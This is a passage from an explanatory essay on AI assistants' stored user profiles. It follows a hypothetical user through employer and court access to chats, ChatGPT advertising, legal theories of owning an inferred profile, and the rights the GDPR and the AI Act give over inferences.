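Employers get much more. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and its European counterpart, the administrators of a business account may access and control a member's account, including its content. If Nadia used her work account to ask about notice periods, her employer might be able to read the question itself, without needing a profile.

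A personal account gives an employee more protection, unless she registered it with her work email address. If she did, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists and share some account information, for example so that the employer can add her to its business plan. The policies don't state that this disclosure alone gives the employer access to her chats, but joining the business plan could.

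### Courts and police

OpenAI's policies allow it to give personal data to the authorities when the law requires it. They also allow disclosure to protect people's safety, or when OpenAI decides at its own discretion that someone has broken its terms. Police may therefore receive a conversation without a court order.

A court can also override a user's decision to delete chats. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts whose owners were not involved in the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until late September. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

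Two US rulings from February 2026 differed on whether people can keep their AI chats out of their own court cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy. The rule protecting preparation for a lawsuit did not cover them either, because his lawyers had not told him to prepare them.

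In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself in an employment case did not have to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The judge applied the same protection for legal preparation and treated the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not count as disclosing the material to her opponent. Neither decision binds other courts, and neither would obviously protect Nadia's question about notice periods, which she asked without a lawyer and before any dispute. If she later sued her employer, its lawyers could ask for that question.

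### Is advertising selling people's intentions?

In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* discussed whether the advertising industry might expand into chatbots next. A month later, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge raised a broader worry in *Beware the Intention Economy*. They argued that companies that had competed for people's attention could start trading in signals of what people intend to do, and could use language models to steer those intentions as well as predict them.

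OpenAI's sales material supports the part about trade. In its August announcement, OpenAI told businesses that people describe their aims, priorities and limits to ChatGPT, which comes close to listing Nadia's goals, values and circumstances. On its page for advertisers, it promises to reach people in "moments of real intent". However, OpenAI sells ad space beside the user's intention and does not share the intention itself with advertisers. The evidence for steering is much weaker, because experiments on persuasion by chatbots show what such systems might do but don't establish that ChatGPT's advertisements do it.

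Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in the *New York Times*. She wrote that people had confided in ChatGPT partly because they believed it had no other agenda. She worried that advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to weaken its principles later, although she expected the first version to follow them and did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

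Events since then fit her account of the incentives but do not yet confirm her prediction. Within seven months, OpenAI had added contact lists, tracking code and bids optimized for clicks and purchases. It also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users inside ChatGPT. But it still labels advertisements, and its minimum size for contact lists is the kind of limit on narrow targeting it promised in February.

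OpenAI replies that advertisements do not influence answers, because they run on separate systems and advertisers cannot alter or rank a response. It also says that advertisers never see chats or memories and receive only totals such as views and clicks. In March 2026 it reported, without giving figures, that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of them. Users' reactions can't show whether the answers stayed independent, since users might not notice a slight preference for one product.

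*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises a related objection, that users cannot audit the answers without access to the training process. Outsiders could compare replies on accounts with and without advertisements, but this would miss a preference trained into the model that serves both. The public therefore has to trust OpenAI's word that it has not biased its answers, although none of this is evidence that it has.

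The promise about advertisers is also narrower than it may sound. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms that allow the company to disclose prompts to third parties. This argument is compatible with the promise, because a third party need not be an advertiser, but a user who reads only that chats "stay private" could easily miss the difference.

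State investigators may be able to check more than users can. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York has subpoenaed the company's records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

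## Does a person own the model a company has of them?

Nadia might object that OpenAI earns money from a conclusion about her life, drawn from her own words, and that the conclusion ought to belong to her. Ownership would put her in a strong position, because property rights bind even people who have no contract with her. If someone takes her bicycle, she can demand it back without any prior agreement between them. But "the model of Nadia" covers several things, and the law treats them differently.

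| What Nadia might claim | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about her | She wants a new job | Nobody owns it |
| The record of her words | Her messages to the assistant | She has copyright in any that are original enough, but the company holds the copy |
| The conclusion | "Is job hunting" | Nobody owns it, though a company may be able to keep it secret |
| The software that drew it | The process that reads her chats | The company owns the code |

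Copyright protects the way someone expresses a fact, but anyone can use the fact itself. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that a telephone company had no copyright in an ordinary alphabetical list of names and numbers, no matter how much work went into compiling it.

There are practical reasons for the rule. If Nadia owned the fact that she wants a new job, a friend who guessed it would need her permission to mention it. Many facts also concern several people. Nadia's profile may note that a friend avoids gluten, but that friend has at least as good a claim to that fact. Laws on privacy, confidentiality and defamation restrict what people may do with facts without making anyone their owner.

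### What a company can claim

Copyright does little for Nadia and not much more for the company. The note "Is job hunting" is too short and too factual for copyright. A long prose profile might contain enough expression, but US courts require a human author. Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* compares a person who skilfully directs an AI twin (a system built to imitate a particular individual) to a painter with a brush. By that comparison, the person might deserve copyright in the result, but Nadia wouldn't get copyright in notes she never asked ChatGPT to write.

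Trade secrecy fits better. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Businesses have long protected customer lists this way, and OpenAI could make a similar claim for its profiles as a collection or for the method behind dreaming. The claim is weaker for an entry that Nadia can read on her memory page. Trade secrecy covers only theft and broken confidences, so a recruiter who independently works out that Nadia wants to leave hasn't violated OpenAI's rights.

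European law also has a database right, which lasts 15 years. It lets a company that has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data stop others from copying a substantial part of it. But in 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the cost of creating the data doesn't count towards that investment. The right may therefore not cover conclusions that a company generates itself. One person's profile is also probably too small a part of a database about hundreds of millions of people to count as substantial.

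The company's main advantage is that it possesses the profile, which it keeps on its own servers. Nadia accesses the profile under a contract the company wrote.

### What the contracts give users

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user keeps her rights in what she provides (Input) and owns what she receives in response (Output). OpenAI owns the services. Neither these terms nor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) mention memory, although by November 2026 the *Service terms* had 16 sections on subjects as specific as voice conversations and financial plugins.

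A saved note doesn't fit well as either Input or Output, because Nadia didn't type "is job hunting" and may never receive it. If she asks ChatGPT what it knows about her, the written answer is Output and she owns it, but the contract doesn't clearly give her ownership of the stored note. If ChatGPT answers aloud, she doesn't own the answer either, because OpenAI excludes voice output from the rights it assigns to users.

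Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) leave the same gap. Anthropic transfers its rights, "if any", in Claude's responses, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. The phrase matters because a company can't transfer a property right that doesn't exist in law.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, compared the terms of six services, including Gemini and Copilot. All six let users keep their rights in inputs and gave them rights in outputs, but also made them liable for both. Every service except DeepSeek banned consumers from using outputs to train models. Ownership of this kind comes with conditions that would be unusual for ordinary possessions.

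Nadia needs control over her profile when she disputes the entry "has coeliac disease", when the company is sold, and when she wants to leave and take the profile with her. If she has only OpenAI's US terms to rely on, she has little control in any of these cases.

- **Dispute.** OpenAI warns that outputs may be wrong and caps its liability at $100 or what she paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.
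- **Sale.** OpenAI may pass its side of the contract to a successor, while Nadia may not transfer hers to anyone. Anthropic may assign its terms "without restriction".
- **Leaving.** She can copy out the entries she can see, but OpenAI forbids automated extraction.

A person could easily copy what a company holds about her if she could see all of it, but most companies have had little reason to release it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes three decades in which each platform built its business on data about a narrow part of a person's life and kept that data inside the platform.

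### Personal data as property or labour

In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) proposed giving people a property right in their personal data. A company would then have to ask before taking the data, and the person could name a price or refuse. Without that right, the company can take the data first and pay compensation later, if a court orders it to. Few people would haggle with every website, so Lessig wanted software to negotiate for them using preferences they had set in advance.

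Such a right would be hard to enforce. In a 2004 lecture on privacy and copyright, Lessig observed that digital networks work by copying, which makes copies very difficult to control. For creative works, he pointed to licences that track use instead of restricting access. A fee for each use might satisfy a musician, but it wouldn't help Nadia much once her employer had learned of her plans.

Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl treat personal data as work rather than property. In Harvard Business Review's *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), they argued that people should be paid for the data they provide, with organisations bargaining for many people at once. Phenomenal World (2020) describes Weyl's target as "technofeudalism", an economy that depends on unpaid contributions from users.

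At today's advertising revenue, the payments might be small. Pandit and colleagues give a projected figure of over 700 million ChatGPT users, so each would receive less than $1.50 a year even if OpenAI handed over all of its $1 billion a year from advertising. But Lanier and Weyl have in mind a much larger part of the economy than one company's advertising, and the total could grow quickly.

A newer argument for ownership comes from Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* They acknowledge that most American and European legal scholars have rejected exclusive ownership of data, partly because "data" could mean almost anything. Their answer is to limit the claim to data that a person has gathered in a private store under her own password. They argue that this data meets three traditional conditions for property:

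1. It has clear boundaries, because it includes only what is in the store.
2. The person has exclusive control, because nobody else has the key.
3. It has value to her.

They argue from this that a person should also own an AI twin built from the data, since an empty data store would be worth nothing.

The argument is stronger for a file that Nadia keeps than for the profile that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI's copy fails the second condition, and Jurcys and colleagues expressly exclude data held elsewhere from the right. Meeting the three conditions shows only that the law could treat something as property. Whether the law should do so depends on the consequences.

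If the law made Nadia the owner of OpenAI's profile of her, she could delete the coeliac entry without proving it false. A buyer of the company would get only the permission she had already given. When she left, she could take the profile and forbid OpenAI to keep a copy. The labour version would give her less, because employees who resign collect their wages but usually leave their work behind, and paying her for a false entry wouldn't correct it.

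Owners can also sign their rights away. Anyone who shares a customized version of ChatGPT already grants OpenAI a worldwide, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to its contents. If Nadia became the owner of her profile tomorrow, OpenAI could ask for a similar licence in its next update to the terms. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that consumers don't read such documents, so she would probably accept. She would still own the profile but could no longer stop OpenAI from using it.

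### Rights that nobody can sell

A law can prevent this by giving Nadia rights that she can't sell or waive, without calling her an owner. Votes work this way, since a citizen has one but may not sell it.

Schwartz (2000), in *Beyond Lessig's Code for Internet Privacy*, made a similar argument against an earlier version of Lessig's proposal. He doubted that a market would protect people who know little about what companies do with their data and have few real alternatives. He favoured fair information practices, which require anyone who holds personal data to explain and limit its use and to let people see and correct their records. European data law takes a similar approach, and OpenAI accepts in its *Europe Terms of Use* that users have "certain statutory rights that cannot be limited or excluded by a contract".

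A right of correction would let Nadia make the company change the coeliac entry, because it is false. It wouldn't help with the entry "is job hunting", which is true, so she would need a right to erase that entry or object to its use. A sale wouldn't change her position, since the buyer would owe her the same duties. Whether she could take the profile with her if she left would depend on how the law defined portability, because a right to take the data she supplied might not cover the company's conclusions about her.

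Jurcys and colleagues say that such rights give people only the illusion of control while the platforms remain the de facto owners. They have a point, because Nadia can't correct an entry she has never seen. But owning the entry wouldn't solve that problem, since she would still have to know where it was before she could ask for it back. The advantage of inalienable rights over ownership is that a person can't give them up with a careless click.

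### A duty of loyalty

Both approaches leave Nadia to look after her own interests. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, would place more of the burden on the company. The law already treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, people who must act in the interests of those who depend on them. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he argued that digital companies should be "information fiduciaries" that owe users confidentiality, care and loyalty, because these companies use what they know about people to predict and control those people's behavior.

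This approach can address uses that don't transfer Nadia's data to anyone. For example, OpenAI might reveal nothing about her if it let her employer hide an advertisement for her job from her, but a loyal adviser would be unlikely to help hide it.

In the coeliac dispute, a duty of care would give the company a reason to check the entry, although Nadia couldn't simply order a change. Balkin says the duties must "run with the data" in a sale, so the buyer would take them on too. His model is less helpful when Nadia leaves. A lawyer must normally hand over a departing client's papers, but American states differ on whether this includes the lawyer's internal notes. A company could similarly hand over Nadia's messages but keep what it concluded from them.

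In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object that the comparison with doctors hides a conflict of interest. A doctor doesn't usually earn more when patients reveal more to advertisers, but a company that depends on targeted advertising earns more when its users do. Its directors also have duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen write that the fiduciary model "could cure at most a small fraction of the problems" with online platforms (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021). They fear it would make people complacent about the power of the largest companies and draw support away from stronger regulation.

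Balkin replies that directors must pursue profits within the law, so a statute creating duties to users would take priority. Investment firms already serve shareholders while owing duties to their clients. He also sees these duties as an addition to competition law and other regulation, which partly answers the worry about complacency.

His reply settles the legal conflict more convincingly than the commercial one. In the earlier auction, OpenAI made 50 cents more from a click by using its conclusion that Nadia was job hunting. She might welcome the recruitment agency's ad or feel betrayed by it. A strict duty of loyalty could ban any use of her profile for advertising, while a weak one might ban only manipulation. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) argues that lawmakers have to decide how demanding the duty should be and which values it serves. It also argues that earlier scholarship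 had not adequately explained what loyalty would require.

Courts are unlikely to settle this question alone. In *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, published by the LPE Project, Harold Feld pointed out that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law. He valued Balkin's idea mainly as a model for legislation.

### The profile as part of the mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) question whether such a record is always separate from the person. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because the stored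 information guides them both in the same way.

They list four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They consider the fourth requirement debatable but give the others a crucial role.

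Most of Nadia's profile is very unlike Otto's notebook. She doesn't need to look up "is job hunting" to know what she wants, and she would immediately reject "has coeliac disease". Otto also consults his notebook himself, whereas the assistant consults Nadia's profile. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. But if the waiter privately decides that she is on a diet, he has formed his own belief about her.

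The argument has more force for someone who relies on an assistant as Otto relies on his notebook. Suppose his notes were in an AI memory and a background process changed "53rd Street" to "51st Street". Clark and Chalmers say that a twin of Otto who wrote 51st Street by mistake believes the museum is there. They leave open what Otto would believe if someone else had tampered with the notebook, but they suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Anthropic's terms allow it to delete a user's data once an account ends. For Otto, that could be closer to an injury than to the loss of a file.

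The philosopher Brie Gertler focuses on the step from thinking with a tool to having beliefs stored in it, which she calls the more contentious part of the argument. Someone can use a calculator constantly without the calculator holding any of their beliefs. Other critics object that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people interpret them, whereas thoughts don't depend on a reader. Clark and Chalmers admit that one could consistently deny that Otto has a belief about the museum by counting only conscious thoughts as beliefs, but then Inga would have no belief about it either until she thinks of it.

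A court could protect Otto without settling this debate, because his dependence on the notes is reason enough. The theory gives Nadia no special claim over the false coeliac entry, since she never accepted the entry. The theory matters more when the company is sold or a user leaves. A new owner would have to preserve Otto's access to the notes he relies on, and if Otto left, he would have a strong claim to take them with him.

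### Other people's part in the conclusion

Anyone who claims sole ownership also has to explain why everyone else who contributed should get nothing. A system can connect Nadia's question about notice periods with a job search only because it has learned from other people's data who tends to ask such questions. It needs her question to infer anything about her plans, but without their data it could only record the question.

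In P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions*, Prewitt argues that one person's data is valuable because it helps to predict the behaviour of people around them, so a decision to disclose it affects those people too. If Nadia sold her profile, the buyer would also learn about her friend's diet and her partner's use of the account.

Jurcys and colleagues discuss an economic argument that a single owner looks after an asset well because she gains when it improves and loses when it is damaged. The argument is weaker for a profile because other people would bear some of the harm. Some legal scholars conclude that communities should decide together what companies may collect and learn.

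The objection applies as much to the company owning the model as to Nadia owning it, since the company didn't produce the patterns alone either. It is a much weaker objection to giving her control. A doctor's diagnosis relies on what medicine has learned from thousands of other patients, but those patients don't get to decide who hears the diagnosis. The people the patterns came from may deserve a say in what a system learns from them, but Nadia has the best claim to decide what happens to a conclusion about her.

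The table below shows how each position, in its usual form, divides the four powers over a user model. A particular law or contract could change the details.

| Position | Make it | See it | Use it | Move or destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Company, with Nadia's permission | Nadia and anyone she allows | Nadia and anyone she allows | Nadia, unless she has signed the right away |
| Labour | Company, in return for payment | Company, and Nadia if her contract provides for it | Company, in return for payment | Company, though Nadia can stop contributing |
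| Inalienable control | Company, within legal limits | Nadia and the company | Company, subject to Nadia's objections | Nadia, within legal limits |
| Duty of loyalty | Company, with care | Company, which must keep it confidential | Company, but not against Nadia's interests | Company, which must bind any buyer to the same duties |
| Extended mind (only entries she relies on and accepts) | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia, and others only in ways that respect her as a person | Nadia |

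## What rights does European law give people over what is inferred about them?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It gives Nadia rights over the entry "is job hunting" but does not make her its owner. It also places duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. If Nadia lives in the EU and uses a personal account, the controller is the company that runs her assistant.

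### Is a conclusion about someone personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and profiling as the automatic use of that data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, interests, finances or performance at work. A system that concludes from two questions that Nadia wants to leave her job is profiling her. She has rights over that conclusion only if it is also personal data, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has approached that question in two ways.

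In the CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos on their cases. Each memo listed the applicant's details and gave a legal analysis, which could include a judgement of how credible the applicant was. The immigration service had released such memos on request until 2009. It stopped partly because of the workload and partly because officials had begun recording their exchanges of views less often.

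The CJEU ruled that details such as name, religion and language were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not. The analysis showed how officials had applied the law, and applicants could not check its accuracy as they could check a date of birth. The service could therefore give them an intelligible summary of their data and withhold the memo. Peers (2014) found the reasoning unconvincing because the text of the law did not suggest such a distinction.

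Three years later, the CJEU took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The examining body and the Irish regulator both told him it wasn't personal data. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

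The entry "is job hunting" is much closer to an examiner's comment than to a legal analysis. It describes Nadia, the company keeps it to adapt the replies she gets, and it can change which advertisement she sees. Under the *YS* ruling, the reasoning behind the entry may still not count as her personal data. A general rule that people who ask about notice periods and CVs are often about to resign is not information about Nadia until a system applies it to her.

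The CJEU returned to identifiability in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court ruled that a person's opinions are necessarily information about that person. It also ruled that coded data can be personal for whoever holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Because the Board could identify the people who commented, it still had to tell them, when it collected their comments, that Deloitte might receive them.

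Nadia's company can always connect the entry to her account, so the entry is personal data when the company holds it. If the company sent her profile to a contractor with a code in place of her name, the contractor might have no duties to her under data protection law, but the company would still have to tell her that contractors receive such data.

### When may a company keep the entry?

A controller needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR lists six, and a company that stores profiles will normally rely on consent, contract or legitimate interest. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned all three. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps unless the users consented.

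The CJEU ruled that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service promised. Personalised content may be useful, but it did not appear indispensable to a social network that could work without it. An assistant can also answer questions without a memory, so a contract is a weak ground for a profile it builds by default. The ground is stronger if the user signed up for a service whose main purpose is to remember things.

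An organisation can rely on legitimate interest only if its interest is genuine, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Meta's personalised advertising failed this test because users could not reasonably expect it without their consent, even on a free service. The outcome is less clear for memory that is used only to improve replies. Nadia would probably expect an assistant to remember that she likes one-page CVs. She might not expect a background process to connect her holiday plans with a question about notice periods and infer that she is leaving her job.

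Consent must be free, specific and informed. The CJEU accepted that people can validly consent to a dominant company processing their data, but they must be able to refuse each operation separately without giving up the whole service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without the processing. Nadia's consent to memory would therefore not cover using that memory for advertising.

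The company's choice of ground also affects what Nadia can do later.

| Legal ground | How Nadia can stop the processing | Does portability apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Withdraw consent at any time | Yes |
| Contract | End the contract | Yes |
| Legitimate interest | Object, with reasons from her own situation (not needed for direct marketing) | No |

### Health, religion and other sensitive conclusions

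To process special category data, a company must meet one of a short list of exceptions, in addition to having a legal basis such as a contract or a legitimate interest. For a commercial assistant, that exception is usually explicit consent.

The CJEU has extended this protection to facts that someone could deduce. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded organisation had refused to file a declaration of interests that would have named their spouse or partner. An ethics commission would have published parts of the declaration online. The court ruled that publishing the name would involve special category data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. A note that names Nadia's partner could also reveal her sexual orientation.

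A deduction need not be certain or true to be protected. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. It had already ruled in the Meta case that the protection applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. The false entry "has coeliac disease" is therefore health data about Nadia. A correct note that her friend avoids gluten for medical reasons would be health data about the friend, who has probably not consented to any use of it.

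It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. A request for a gluten-free cake suggests a medical condition less strongly than an order for medicine does. But under the Meta ruling, if a company gathers sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. A long chat history could easily be such a set.

Regulators have also read the category broadly. In a decision summarised by Europrivacy, Norway's data protection authority classed use of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, as in itself data about sexual orientation. The decision concerned Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, which had handled data showing that particular people used the app.

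### "Is job hunting", one right at a time

When a company collects data, it must tell people its purposes, its legal ground, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. It can do much of this with general statements in a privacy policy. For data that it did not get from the person, it must also list the categories of data. The law is unsettled on whether this rule covers conclusions that the company draws itself. Even if it does, Nadia would learn nothing about the job search from a category such as "inferred interests", so she may have to ask.

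**Access.** Nadia can request a copy of her data for free, and the company normally has a month to reply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, advises that this right covers inferred data, such as the results of personalisation. The ChatGPT users whose memories Dash and colleagues studied obtained their files this way. A 2023 CJEU ruling also requires the copy to reproduce the data faithfully, so a summary like the one in *YS* would no longer always be enough.

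A copy of the entry would not explain how the system reached it, but people can sometimes demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated the customer a poor credit risk. The CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. In Nadia's case, the company could tell her how much lower its estimate would have been without her question about the CV.

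Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't simply refuse on that ground, but must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. That right clearly applies to automated decisions with serious effects. The GDPR's wording leaves room to argue that the right goes further, but Nadia could not count on an explanation of a note that only affects the tone of her replies.

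The right to **correction** covers the false entry "has coeliac disease". Loomba and Leong treat mistaken memories of this kind as breaches of the duty to keep data accurate. The entry "is job hunting" will need correcting only once Nadia signs a new contract, and it would still be accurate then if it were worded "was job hunting in May".

Estimates and opinions are harder to dispute. In *Nowak*, the CJEU noted that a candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam, since the script was meant to record what he knew at the time. He could use it if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers. The regulators' guidance on profiling gives the example of a patient whom a clinic's software places in a high-risk group for heart disease. The classification can be statistically correct even if the patient never falls ill, in which case the patient can add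 a statement but may not be able to remove the label. Similarly, if the system stored "65% likely to be job hunting", Nadia could be happy in her job and still have no false figure to correct. Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed a right to reasonable inferences to deal with such cases.

The rights to object and to erasure are more useful against a true entry. Nadia can stop the company from using the entry for direct marketing, including related profiling, without giving a reason. If the company relies on legitimate interest for other uses, she can object for reasons specific to her situation, such as the risk that her employer finds out. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw that consent.

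Once the company has no remaining ground for processing the entry, it must erase it, unless it needs the entry for a legal obligation or a legal claim. But the GDPR treats the entry and the chats it was inferred from as separate data. If Nadia has only the entry erased, a process that rereads her chats could produce it again. To prevent this, she would also need to object to the profiling or delete the chats.

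The right to data portability covers only data that a person "provided" to the controller. The regulators' 2017 guidelines interpret "provided" broadly, to include both what someone types into a form and what they generate by using a service, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. The guidelines exclude what the controller creates by analysing those data, such as a credit score or an assessment of someone's health.

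Nadia could therefore take her question about notice periods to a competitor, but not the conclusion "is job hunting". If she had typed "I'm looking for a new job", the same fact would be portable. Excluding inferences from portability only partly protects the company's analysis from rivals, because the right of access still covers the conclusion. Nadia could request a copy and upload it elsewhere herself, but she would have no right to a machine-readable format or a direct transfer between the companies.

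Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Dinner suggestions and most advertisements don't have significant enough effects to be covered.

A score can count as a decision even if another organisation acts on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a person's credit score was an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the result. If an assistant company sold employers a score for how likely each worker was to resign, and employers based promotions on it, the company would probably be making decisions about those workers under Article 22 of the GDPR.

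### Do activations count as processing?

While the assistant answers Nadia's question about notice periods, the network may represent her as an employee who wants to leave. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including "use", and sets no minimum duration. Her message is personal data because the company can link it to her account. Running the message through the network is therefore almost certainly processing, even if the activations last less than a second.

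It is less clear whether the activations also contain personal data separate from Nadia's message, and the CJEU has not decided this. Under the *Nowak* test, an assumption that changes the reply Nadia gets has an effect on her. But nobody can read the assumption without a tool such as a probe, and even a probe may pick up the subject of the conversation rather than a belief about the user.

A 2018 ruling by Germany's constitutional court supports a broad reading, although it concerned police powers under German constitutional law and doesn't bind anyone interpreting the GDPR. The court decided that police interfere with drivers' rights when they scan number plates, even if the software finds no match and deletes the plate immediately. It thus rejected the idea that data are harmless because they disappear quickly.

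Under a broad reading, an assistant's momentary assumption that Nadia has coeliac disease could count as health data, and the company might need her explicit consent before the assistant answered a question about cake. The rights of access and correction would add little, since the numbers encoding the assumption would be gone before she could exercise either right. Courts may hesitate to adopt a rule that would make ordinary conversation so difficult.

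The answer is clearer if the company stores something. Some services keep a model's intermediate numbers for minutes or hours so that the next reply takes less computation. If a company ran a probe on those numbers and saved the result as "likely job hunter", it would have created an ordinary inferred entry, and the person would have all the rights that apply to such entries.

### What regulators have published about memory

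In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the guidance applies the main GDPR duties to agents' features, including memory. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* adds that the controller must design and document where data flow. This matters when an agent uses other companies' services, because each transfer could leave another company holding Nadia's profile.

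The EDPB (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission, due the same year, on how data protection law fits with the EU's AI Act. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymous data, as described by Europrivacy, propose three tests: nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer information from it. If data fail a test, a company needs to analyse them further before calling them anonymous. Chats that a company keeps for training after removing names could easily fail the inference test.

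Memory kept on a user's own phone or computer may come under a different law, the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners. *Memory as cookies?* argues that the directive covers local AI memory because software stores information on the user's device and reads it back later, often to recognise and profile the user, as cookies do. The directive generally requires consent unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. On this reading, keeping Nadia's profile on her laptop would not in itself remove the company's need for her consent.

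### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act prohibits some practices outright, even with the person's consent. The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three kinds of ban could affect user models:

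- **Manipulation.** A system may not use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.
- **Emotions at work and school.** An employer or school may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
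- **Beliefs from biometric data.** A system may not use data about people's bodies, such as their faces, to sort them individually by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation.

These bans do not cover most profiles built from conversations. A shop's AI assistant that estimated Nadia's doubts and talked her into buying an overpriced CV service might be manipulative, but her loss would probably be too small to count as significant harm. The third ban does not cover a system that infers her religion from what she types, though the GDPR's rules on special category data do.

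The ban on inferring emotions has a similar gap. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interpreted it to cover only systems that use biometric data. An employer could not use AI to detect stress in Nadia's voice or typing rhythm, but the ban would not stop it from analysing the words she wrote to a workplace assistant.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The changes to the AI Act went through separately, and the Council, which represents the member states, was due to approve them in June 2026. The data protection changes have moved more slowly. The Council announced its position on them on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European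 Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. The two can negotiate a final text only after that, so the GDPR still applied unchanged in early December 2026.

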